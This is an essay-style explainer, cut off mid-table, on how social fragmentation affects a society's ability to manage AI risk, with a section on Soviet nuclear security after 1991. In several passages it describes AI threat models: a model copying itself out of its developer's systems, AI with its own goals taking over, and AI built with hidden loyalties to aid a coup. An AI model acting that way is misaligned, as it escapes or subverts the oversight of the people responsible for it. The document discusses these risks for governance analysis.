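# Social fragmentation and the capacity to manage risks from advanced AI

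## Social fragmentation and the work of managing AI risk

Social fragmentation is the weakening of social cohesion, which is the trust, shared identity and willingness to cooperate among a society's members and between them and its institutions. It ranges from mild forms, in which supporters of rival parties treat one another as enemies, to civil war and the collapse of the state. It matters to AI governance, the laws and institutions by which people try to steer artificial intelligence, because protecting a society from a dangerous technology takes much cooperation. People disagree, however, about whether fragmentation raises the overall risk from AI.

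### Cohesion, polarization and state capacity

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people because they support the other political side. It is distinct from disagreement about policy, since two neighbors may want the same tax rate and still dread their children marrying someone who supports the other party. State capacity is a government's ability to raise money, enforce rules and deliver services across its territory.

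These things often occur together, but they can easily occur separately. The United States has severe affective polarization, but its federal government collects trillions of dollars in tax and controls all of its territory. Tanzania in the 1970s was one of the poorest countries in the world and its state could deliver little, but its more than one hundred ethnic groups shared Swahili as a common language and had a fairly strong national identity. East Germany policed its population closely, while its citizens wondered which of their friends were informers. In Somalia after 1991, by contrast, the central state and trust between clans both failed at about the same time.

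Somalia is a hard case to learn from. When a country at war handles a disaster badly, the cause may be that people distrusted the authorities or that there were hardly any authorities, and these problems have different remedies.

### Which AI risks

Three kinds of harm are at issue. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The third is damage to institutions, as when convincing fabricated evidence makes courts, elections or public health advice harder to trust. This overlaps with what some researchers call structural risk, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains as harm from the way a system reshapes its surroundings, which requires neither a malicious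 user nor a malfunction.

As of late 2026, frontier models, the most capable at a given time, already work as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the learned numbers that make it up), so its developer cannot recall it. Methods for aligning and monitoring all these systems are still imperfect.

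The scale of harm varies widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An existential catastrophe is worse because it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three such outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent loss of human control over the future. It excludes disasters that humanity could recover from, however many people they killed.

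### Five tasks

Managing AI risk involves at least five jobs, which need very different numbers of people. The figures in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Task | Who must cooperate | How many people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing danger | Staff and evaluators at AI labs, security firms, hospitals, government monitors | Hundreds to thousands, though one may be enough to raise the alarm |
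| Agreeing on a response | Ministers, legislators, heads of labs, sometimes foreign governments | A few dozen to several hundred |
| Enforcing rules on developers | Regulators, courts, labs, cloud and chip companies | Dozens to a few thousand |
| Securing public compliance | The general population | Millions |
| Repairing damage | Emergency services, operators of power, water and networks, software suppliers, the people hit | Thousands to millions |

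Noticing danger depends on someone seeing a warning sign, passing it on, and being believed. AI labs have built part of this process for themselves. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, which are levels of model capability at which stricter safeguards must apply. But each company has its own triggers, sorted by type of hazard, and some events fit none of them. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. It is unclear whether that would count as an emergency. Nuclear safety has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so officials in different countries need not argue over terms during a crisis. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain signals of disease within a fixed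 time. Both are precedents by analogy, and Mengesha concedes that AI harms are less clearly defined than a reactor accident or an outbreak.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that polarization makes legislation on pressing dangers harder to pass, because a polarized public elects representatives who are unwilling to compromise. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. Agreement can also fail without hostility. Mengesha points to experiments modeled on climate change, in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid crossing a disastrous threshold. When the players do not know where the threshold lies, or how bad crossing it would be, their contributions collapse, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. The thresholds for AI are also unknown, so a deadlock over AI policy is weak evidence of social fragmentation, since uncertainty could produce the same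 result.

A polarized but capable state ought to do best at enforcing rules on developers. Few companies train frontier models, and they need enormous data centers, so a regulator with legal powers and competent staff can find them even if it is unpopular. But a government may have no such company within its borders, and then even an excellent civil service has nobody to regulate. Enforcement also becomes harder once a developer releases a model's weights, because the conduct of everyone with suitable hardware then matters, not just that of a few firms.

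Public compliance matters for some AI dangers and hardly at all for others. If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, the response would require millions of people to accept quarantine, masks or vaccines, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect their compliance to depend on trust in the political system. After a large cyberattack, households might have to install updates or put up with power cuts. Shutting down a misbehaving model inside one company's data center requires no public cooperation.

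Repair involves people whom no government controls. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI, describes an example from Australia. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, disrupted banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications there, and losses exceeded one billion Australian dollars. The outage involved neither an attacker nor AI, but it is a useful analogy because Australia was exposed to a foreign supplier's mistake despite having a functioning government and plenty of skilled staff.

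Response and repair get less attention than prevention. Mengesha finds that labs' safety policies are strong on testing models and restricting their release, but give little detail on what the various parties would do together if those measures failed. This is because everyone benefits from preparedness, while the costs fall on the firms that slow down or pay for standby capacity. Mengesha proposes a public registry where labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if this happens, we will do that" plans in advance, perhaps backed by bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. The bonds, at least, would depend on state capacity, because a public authority would have to be able to tell whether a company had kept its word.

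The head counts give a first idea of where fragmentation would do harm. Distrust among ordinary citizens directly affects compliance and some kinds of repair. It affects enforcement only through politics, for instance if a new government fires the regulators. A falling-out among a few dozen officials and executives could wreck agreement even in a society whose citizens get along well.

### Fragmentation as an existential risk factor

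The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the usual vocabulary for indirect dangers of this sort in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. He explained his reason in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord said that dividing the total risk by threat, such as asteroids or supervolcanoes, is only one way to divide it, and that some conditions make several threats worse even though they would not destroy humanity's future by themselves.

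EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, which draws on Ord's book, defines such a condition as one that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paraphrase of Ord also covers anything that reduces our ability to respond to one, and that is the part of the definition under which fragmentation most naturally falls. Ord measures the size of a factor's contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

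$$\Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{now}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\min})$$

Here $X$ is an existential catastrophe, $f_{\text{now}}$ is the factor's present level and $f_{\min}$ is the lowest level it could take.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 5 percent at today's level of social fragmentation and would be 4 percent if fragmentation were at its minimum. Fragmentation then contributes 1 percentage point, and the other 4 would remain even in the most cohesive society possible.

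Contributions calculated this way need not add up to the total risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening and requires both a deadlocked legislature and a rushed lab. Removing either one brings the risk to zero, so each contributes 2 percentage points, and their contributions add up to 4. This isn't a flaw in the formula, but it means that even if fragmentation contributes a lot to a risk, other causes could too.

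The subtraction is meaningful only if the lowest level of fragmentation is also described. A dictatorship that jails its opponents may show very little open political hostility, but few people mean this when they wish for a less divided society.

The best-known estimate of this type concerns war between states, not division within a country. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) reports Ord's guess that great power war accounts for about a tenth of a total existential risk of one in six over the next hundred years, or roughly 1.7 percentage points.

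*A critique of The Precipice*, written as part of a seven-week exercise in finding fault with one chapter of the book, praises the idea of risk factors but doubts the numbers. It found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and its four authors could not agree whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. The effect of a risk factor is even harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two such probabilities, one of them for a world that nobody has seen. The formula is useful mainly because it requires anyone who calls fragmentation a risk factor to say what would go differently without it.

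### Measuring a society's capacity

A more practical approach starts from things governments already count. Disaster researchers split risk into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it, and how vulnerable they are if it reaches them. *Risk decomposition*, a lesson from a textbook on AI safety, uses icy roads as its example. Grit reduces the hazard, and driving less reduces exposure. To extend the example, a seat belt reduces vulnerability. Tests of AI models mostly measure the hazard. Gandhi and colleagues want to measure the society the hazard would affect, and they sort its features into three categories.

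- Vulnerability covers background conditions that predispose a society to harm, such as poor population health or heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers the resources and systems that let a society absorb and recover from a shock in its immediate aftermath: emergency services, stocks of medicine, teams that respond to cyberattacks.
- Adaptive capacity covers the policies and investments by which a society reduces a risk over years, for example training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

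Gandhi and colleagues admit that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. They considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but dropped the idea because nobody could readily measure that harm.

Each heading then has indicators. State capacity appears under vulnerability, with three suggested proxies: tax revenue as a share of GDP, the government's control of its territory, and the skills and impartiality of the public service. "Democracy and peace" is also under vulnerability but has no proxy, only a reference to an existing index of cyber risk.

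Gandhi and colleagues tried the prototype on Australia, using public data and covering only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. The results were mixed. Australia ranked first in the world for real-time disease surveillance on the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, but it did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. An international cybersecurity index placed it in the top tier, but only 15 percent of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The cybersecurity results are a reason to be wary of relying on rankings, since a country can apparently rank highly while failing to meet its own standards.

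The trial has only one figure for the conditions closest to fragmentation, a score of 80.1 percent and a rank of 31st for "political and security risk". That score combines government effectiveness, social unrest, crime, terrorism, territorial control and armed conflict, so a polarized country with a strong state could score the same as a less polarized one with a weak state. The prototype does not measure trust between citizens or dislike across party lines. It has good coverage of emergency preparedness, which helps with noticing danger and repairing damage, but almost nothing on whether leaders could agree or whether the public would go along with them.

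Gandhi and colleagues describe their assessment of Australia as exploratory and did not attempt an overall score. Their main practical difficulty was that, without a defined ideal or comparable data from other countries, they found it hard to judge whether Australia's performance was adequate. They do not know how much weight each indicator deserves or how the indicators affect one another, and they call for evidence on how AI harms arise before anyone settles on a final list. The assessment also covers only one point in time, which is a greater limitation for measuring political trust than for counting hospital beds, because a coup or a disputed election can change trust within weeks.

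They also considered a category for loss of control but left it out because they judged that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to handle it were still underdeveloped. Countries can learn from past cyberattacks and epidemics, but nobody has yet worked out what a country should measure to know whether it could cope with AI systems that people cannot stop.

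## Five arguments about how fragmentation affects AI risk

Nobody has measured how much fragmentation changes the risk from AI, so the arguments about it rest on general principles. Most were written about other subjects, such as rivalry between states, economic growth or dictatorship, and need an extra step before they apply to a divided society.

### Fragmentation makes danger harder to manage

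The basic worry is that conflict destroys the cooperation that safety requires. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, includes conflict because even a war that humanity survived would erode international trust and so make other dangers harder to reduce.

Stephen Clare's 2022 model is the most detailed attempt to quantify the risk of great power conflict. Clare estimated that, before 2100, there is about a 35 percent chance of a serious, direct war between great powers, about a 10 percent chance of one deadlier than World War II, and a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster due to great power war.

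Clare considered three ways rivalry could lead to disaster. War could cause a catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or something worse. It could also leave a weakened world that succumbs to the next disaster, or a victor who imposes one system of government forever. Finally, tension could aggravate other risks without any fighting. More than 99 percent of the risk in the model comes from weapons that do not exist yet. Clare thought it more likely than not that such weapons would appear this century. If no great power war occurred, he gave a 5 to 30 percent chance that anyone would deploy them, and a 0.1 to 15 percent chance that deployment would lead to an existential catastrophe. If a war did occur, his estimates were 30 to 70 percent and 0.5 to 25 percent.

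Multiplying the low ends of Clare's ranges gives a risk of 0.005 percent without a war and 0.15 percent with one, a thirtyfold increase. Multiplying the high ends gives 4.5 percent and 17.5 percent, about a fourfold increase. On these figures, war considerably increases the danger from new weapons, but the high and low estimates of that danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred, with or without a war.

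Clare was too unsure of how international tension affects cooperation to include it in his calculation, though this is the path that most resembles social fragmentation. Hostile governments find it harder to agree on treaties and are more willing to gamble on new weapons. But they also invest in defenses, which could help against accidents as well as attacks, and he could not tell which effect was larger. *Great power conflict*, a later career guide from 80,000 Hours, calls international tension a risk factor outright and puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05 to 2 percent, which is hardly more precise than Clare's estimate.

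Both estimates are about states, but *The top X-factor EA neglects* (2022), an essay published under the name Yelnats T.J., applies the argument to division within the United States. It argues that polarization there eventually leads to authoritarian rule or civil conflict, probably after a failed attempt to seize power, and that either would be bad for AI safety. An authoritarian government would want to use AI to suppress its opponents and would be less inclined to listen to experts who urged caution. A weakened United States would tempt China and others to compete harder in military AI. Many AI safety organizations are American and would be caught up in the turmoil.

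Yelnats T.J. gave a very high forecast, a 60 percent chance that the United States, starting from its situation in 2022, would pass the point of no return within ten years. The essay cites research by the political scientist Barbara Walter, which found a 4 percent annual risk of civil conflict in countries that are only partly democratic and whose politics are organized along ethnic lines. That compounds to about 34 percent over ten years, and Yelnats T.J. has since questioned whether even that figure applies. Other indices still rated the United States a democracy, and researchers suspect that partial democracy predicts civil war mainly because it tends to go with weak government. The forecast also covers a large increase in minority rule, not just civil war.

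Cullen (2021), in *EA and the Possible Decline of the US*, was much less alarmed, saying only that the chance of collapse within 50 years exceeded 0.5 percent and that collapse was neither imminent nor likely in the foreseeable future. Cullen's definition of collapse also included the end of democratic rule, so the two writers seem to disagree about the facts. But Cullen is more concrete about what could go wrong with AI: fighting might destroy AI labs, a new regime might coerce or expropriate them, someone might seize their facilities, or development might shift to other countries.

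Neither essay explains very well why a slower or more quarrelsome society would be worse at handling AI in particular. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, come closer. Their target is the view that a country should rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, before its rivals do. They describe five ways this could end in catastrophe:

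1. AI systems with goals of their own take over.
2. Whoever controls the AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
3. A state that expects to lose the race starts a preventive war.
4. A series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
5. Competition leads people to hand over power to AI bit by bit, although each system does what its user asked.

Solving the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems act as their designers and users intend, would remove only the danger of a takeover by disobedient systems. The other dangers also require social responses. For example, someone has to keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, and the United States and China would need an agreement that leaves the loser of a race with no reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the social risks and capacities argument. Its crucial premise is that many social processes can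 go only so fast. Public deliberation takes time, as does legislation, especially in a democracy, and institutions need years to adjust to a new technology. A race shortens the time available and encourages secrecy, so the public can't deliberate properly about what is going on.

The argument needs one small extra step, which is that a divided society gets less done than a united one in the same number of years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not show this, because they write about AI races rather than distrust between citizens, but it is plausible for any task that requires a legislature or the public.

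The main reply is that other societies would remain if one collapsed. David Manheim, responding to Cullen, argued that empires have collapsed before and that an American decline would probably take decades, during which other countries would make up for most of the loss, so humanity would very likely be fine. Cullen answered that a sudden collapse, like the Soviet one, worried him more than a slow decline like that of France or Spain. For AI, whether Manheim's reply holds depends on the task. Other countries can fund safety research or host a summit, but they cannot easily inspect a lab in California if the American government has stopped doing so.

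### Conflict slows AI and so buys time

If AI is dangerous mainly because it is arriving before people are ready, anything that delays it might help, even things that are otherwise terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made an argument of this kind about recessions in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He reasoned that safety work is mostly serial, because each insight depends on the one before, so doubling the number of researchers does not halve the time it takes. Building powerful AI without much regard for safety is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from computing power. Economic growth supplies more people and more computers, so it speeds up unsafe AI more than safety work. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

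A commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth* attributes a simpler version to the computer engineer Wei Dai. In this version, safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to address this imbalance.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about growth also applies to war, though he did not suggest that anyone should deliberately slow the world economy, let alone start a war. Frontier AI depends on compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run models, and a war could cut off the supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would almost certainly slow AI down, though estimates of the delay vary enormously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to value delay. If development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn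 from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised several objections that apply even better to war. One was that if everything slows equally, safety work slows too, and the same outcome arrives later. Another was that a cold war between China and the United States would reduce growth but strongly accelerate research with military uses. The original Cold War supports this, since the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, by 80,000 Hours' count. A third commenter wanted people to develop AGI in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and feared that prolonged stagnation would make everyone more cutthroat.

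The Taiwan essay raises a similar worry. If governments came to see AI as a matter of national security during a war, they would likely attack chip factories and start secret crash programs, leaving little room for safety research or coordination. But the essay allows that the two sides might sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI would arrive much later.

So the argument turns on how much preparation survives the conflict. Suppose that a society at peace prepares at a rate of $k$ units a year and that dangerous AI is $T$ years away. It will complete $kT$ units in time. Now suppose that conflict delays the AI by $d$ years but cuts the rate to $k'$. Total preparation rises only if

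$$k'(T+d) > kT, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{k'}{k} > \frac{T}{T+d}.$$

If dangerous AI is four years away and conflict delays it by two, then $T/(T+d)$ is 4/6, so the society comes out ahead only if it keeps more than two thirds of its yearly rate during the conflict. If it would complete 10 units a year in peacetime, it would complete 40 in four years. At 8 units a year during the conflict, it would complete 48 in six years, which is more than in peacetime. At 6 units a year, it would complete only 36.

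The table shows how the threshold changes with other invented values. The last row represents a conflict that speeds AI up by a year.

| Years until dangerous AI in peacetime | Delay due to conflict | Share of the yearly rate that conflict must leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 years | More than 33% |
| 4 | 2 years | More than 67% |
| 10 | 2 years | More than 83% |
| 4 | None | More than 100% |
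| 4 | Minus 1 year | More than 133% |

A delay of fixed length matters most to people who think dangerous AI is close. Someone who expects it next year could accept losing well over half of each year's preparation in exchange for two more years, while someone who expects it in ten years could accept losing very little. If conflict speeds up AI development, preparation has to go faster than in peacetime to get as much done before dangerous AI arrives.

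This calculation ignores the war's direct harm, which most people would consider a decisive objection even if the calculation favored the war. It also assumes that only the total amount of preparation matters, so that six slow years are as good as four fast ones with the same total. Yudkowsky's point about serial work suggests that calendar time has a value of its own, which would favor delay. But some preparation can be undone, for instance when a government withdraws from a treaty. The war is also unlikely to slow every task equally. Alignment researchers far from the fighting might keep nearly their usual pace, while talks between the warring governments might stop altogether.

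### Dispersed power prevents shared mistakes and coups

Clare doubted that division is always bad, mainly because united people can all be wrong together. He suggested that COVID-19 could have been even worse if every country had adopted policies like those of the United States. Countries that do not coordinate try different policies, and some of those will probably work well.

Whether independent national policies reduce AI risk depends on how many countries need to get their policy right. Suppose that any one policy has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong. If three countries follow the same policy, the chance that all three fail is 20 percent. If they choose independently, it is only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Independent choices are therefore better if humanity needs just one country to succeed, say to preserve a working government or invent a vaccine. But they also raise the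 chance that at least one country fails from 20 percent to about 49 percent, so a shared policy is better if a single failure is enough to release something that harms everyone.

Dispersed power may also protect against tyranny. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The paper notes that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced them, no one would be left to refuse. Someone might also build hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems, or keep the best systems for cyberattack and strategic planning to themselves. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share access to their strongest systems among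 several parties and audit them for secret loyalties, and governments to buy critical AI from more than one independent supplier.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a related program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin thinks people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down both have too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power." He would rather speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without a central protector. His priorities in *The d/acc Vision* (2024) include computer security, protection against disease, and tools that help the public work out what is true.

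Nick Bostrom's essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known challenge to this line of thought. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to blow up a city, but in a population of billions that is enough people to cause devastation. The hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced technology will make devastation very likely unless humanity gains much stronger powers to police individuals and coordinate governments.

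Bostrom presents it as a hypothesis that the urn contains a black ball. If it does, dispersed power is dangerous, because each additional independent group makes it more likely that someone will use the technology. Open-weight models would be dangerous for the same reason if they became capable enough to help a few people cause mass death. But the remedy would require something like a worldwide surveillance system, and Bostrom recognizes that a would-be dictator would want to capture it.

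Buterin's answer is in effect to change the technology so that defenders have the advantage. If vaccines and secure software improve faster than pathogens and hacking tools, one malicious group can do only limited damage, and power can safely stay dispersed. Coinlive, another cryptocurrency site, reports that he has also proposed legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through industrial computing hardware. Liability would need functioning courts, and the pause would need a good deal of international agreement.

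Davidson and Buterin want many centers of power that can check one another, but a cohesive society can have these too, which weakens any defense of fragmentation based on these ideas. Switzerland's 26 cantons have wide powers of their own, and few people would call the country fragmented. Sharing access to an AI system among several parties, or auditing it for hidden loyalties, is easier if the parties trust the auditor. A country whose factions hate each other may be more exposed to a coup, since each side has reason to support a strongman who promises to keep the other out.

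### A shared threat brings people together

Fragmentation may end on its own once the danger from AI becomes obvious. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from another planet. An AI system that had escaped human control would be about as close to such a threat as people are likely to face. Some people who work on AI safety hope for a "warning shot," an AI accident frightening enough to make governments cooperate but small enough to survive.

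There is some experimental support for the general idea. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma into two groups and had them compete until they were raiding each other's cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not end the hostility. They made peace after the researchers gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, such as fixing the camp's water supply and moving a stalled truck. The result is less robust than it sounds, because in a similar experiment the year before, the boys refused to become enemies and began to suspect that the staff were manipulating them. Conflict between boys at a camp is also only loosely analogous to conflict between nuclear powers.

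The eradication of smallpox is a better example of how governments can cooperate without liking each other. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign in 1958, during the Cold War, and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. American epidemiologists helped lead the work. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

But governments often fail to unite against common dangers such as global warming and pandemics. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American conduct over Taiwan. After invading Ukraine, Russia reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

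Neither superpower gained a military advantage by letting smallpox persist, but a government that sees AI as both a danger and a source of power has a reason to want restraint from everyone except itself. The source of the threat is also easier to dispute with AI than with a virus, although politicians have tried to blame viruses on particular countries. After a major AI incident, people would want to know whose model was involved, who had been using it and whether the harm was deliberate. An ambiguous incident could easily unite each side against the other. Some research on people who have lived through war finds that they become more cooperative, but mainly with members of their own group.

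This argument is strongest for threats that are visible, clearly shared by everyone, and useless as weapons. A loss of control over AI might qualify if everyone recognized it. Misuse probably wouldn't, since there would be a human culprit and often a suspected sponsor. Loss of control may also give little visible warning, in which case people would unite too late.

### A few people decide before society can react

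The arguments above assume that society has time to respond. If takeoff is fast, meaning that AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, trust between members of society may hardly matter. Suppose AI systems become good enough to do most AI research. They build better systems, which do the research faster still, and within months one company has AI far more capable than anyone else's. A legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a single bill. The outcome would then depend mostly on what a few executives and engineers decide, and it would be much the same whether the society around them was harmonious or close to civil war.

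I.J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both taken fast versions of it seriously for many years. In an 80,000 Hours interview excerpted by *News You Can Use* (2025), Tom Davidson, lead author of the report on coups, said it was surprisingly plausible that a tiny group, possibly one person, could gain an extreme degree of control over how AI is built and used. One reason is that developing a frontier system already took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which few organizations could afford. Davidson does not conclude that society is irrelevant, and his report asks for more government oversight of frontier AI projects, which has to be in place before takeoff begins.

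Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one company or country could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but it isn't clear that it would dominate those at level 29, so dominance may require a very large lead. They give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to achieve. Extra data and computing power seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pulling ahead. Rivals can train their own models on a leader's outputs. A well-resourced state could probably steal the model weights. They rate AI companies' security at around level 2 or 3, on a scale where level 5 would stop the most determined state attackers. A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might also sabotage the leading lab or bomb its data center. They admit that the question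 is open, because AI systems that discover better training methods might escape the diminishing returns.

If they are right, even a fast takeoff would soon involve foreign governments and security services, perhaps at war with each other. Relations between states would then matter a great deal, although affective polarization among ordinary citizens might still matter little.

A second reply is that fragmentation can affect the decisions before the takeoff begins. Boards and investors choose the few people who make those decisions, laws constrain them, and their employees may or may not feel safe reporting a problem. A polarized country could enter the takeoff with weaker rules, or with lab leaders who believe that their political enemies will win if they slow down. This influence is hard to measure, but it exists even if the decisive period lasts only a week. The argument is therefore more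 convincing about repair and public compliance, which are slow, than about oversight of the labs.

### What each argument predicts

More than one of these arguments could be right. For example, a war might both delay chip production and wreck a safety treaty. But the arguments lead to different expectations about what happens when a divided society faces a dangerous technology, an epidemic or an attack.

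| Argument | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragmentation makes danger harder to manage | Divided societies notice danger later, comply less and suffer more than united ones of similar wealth and state capacity | Divided societies do just as well, or the difference disappears once state capacity is taken into account |
| Conflict buys time | War delays dangerous technology while most safety work continues | War speeds the technology up, or stops safety work |
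| Dispersed power protects | Independent authorities catch or avoid errors that a single one would have made everywhere | A failure by one small group or one weak authority harms everyone |
| A shared threat unites | After an attack or outbreak, hostility falls and former opponents work together | People blame their opponents and cooperate only with their own side |
| A few people decide | A handful of insiders settle the outcome, and public trust makes little difference | Courts, voters or foreign governments change what the insiders do in time |

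The comparison in the first row is the hardest to make because trust and state capacity often fail together, as in Somalia. Evidence for the last row is limited because no fast takeoff has happened. Past cases can show whether small groups tend to act before anyone can stop them, but not how they would behave with AI that was improving itself every week.

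## The Soviet collapse and the security of nuclear material

In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries, leaving behind the largest nuclear arsenal in the world. No other nuclear power has collapsed, so this is the best historical test of whether dangerous technology is lost or stolen when the state guarding it fails. No Soviet warhead is known to have gone missing, but thieves stole some uranium and plutonium.

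### What the Soviet Union left behind

Even the size of the arsenal was uncertain. *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (Allison, 2012) puts it at 35,000 weapons, and *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) at about 30,000. Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, assumed 25,000 in a television interview that month. He said that even if the Soviets did an excellent job and kept control of 99 percent of the weapons, they would still lose control of 250.

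About 3,200 strategic warheads, the large ones meant for cities and missile bases, were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Most were on missiles ready to fire at the United States. Ukraine alone had about 1,900, which would have made it the third-largest nuclear power. The Soviet Union also had at least 22,000 tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. About 14,000 of these were outside Russia. Allison worried more about theft of the tactical weapons, because some would fit in a duffel bag and several of the new countries, including Georgia and Tajikistan, were sliding into armed conflict.

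Nuclear bombs are made from plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has an unusually large share of the isotope uranium-235. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister disclosed that the country had up to 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, much more than American analysts had thought. The Soviet state had deterred theft mainly by tightly controlling everyone, and many sites had poor locks and records. After a naval officer stole four kilograms of uranium in 1993, a Russian investigator concluded that stealing potatoes would have been harder.

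The people who handled this material were running out of money. A July 1994 cable from the US embassy in Moscow, published by the National Security Archive (2014), reported that staff at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months. Two years later Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of the laboratories, killed himself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* reports that his note gave shame as part of the reason. By then his staff had gone five months without pay, and their wages, when they came, averaged about $30 a month. At some other sites, guards left their posts to look for food.

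The Soviet biological weapons program had employed tens of thousands of people, in violation of a treaty the country signed in 1972. One of its largest plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tons of anthrax in wartime. After 1991 many of the program's scientists needed work, and Iran approached several and reportedly hired a few. This program was harder to clean up than the nuclear one because nobody can confiscate what a scientist knows, and anyone with a vial of a dangerous microbe can grow more of it.

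### The Nunn–Lugar program

When Cheney was asked what the United States could do about loose weapons, he had little to suggest except preparing for the worst. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, came up with a plan that let the Defense Department spend $400 million of its existing budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. It was too late in the year for hearings, so they attached the plan to a bill already moving through Congress. The program's official name became Cooperative Threat Reduction.

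The program had four main jobs. The first was to remove the strategic weapons from the three smaller republics. Ukraine was the difficult case because its leaders wanted protection from Russia. In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a deal under which Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia in return for security assurances and reactor fuel worth as much as the uranium in the warheads. The United States paid to destroy Ukraine's missiles, silos and bombers. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine in 1996.

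Second, the program worked to make storage and transport safer inside Russia. Third, it paid for better protection of uranium and plutonium at laboratories, shipyards and factories. The Energy Department took on much of this work, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the department with also helping Russia shut down reactors that produced plutonium. Finally, from 1994, a center in Moscow used American, European and Japanese money to pay former weapons researchers to do civilian work.

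The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran the Defense Department's share, kept a running count of the results. These figures are from its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| Item | 1994 baseline | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
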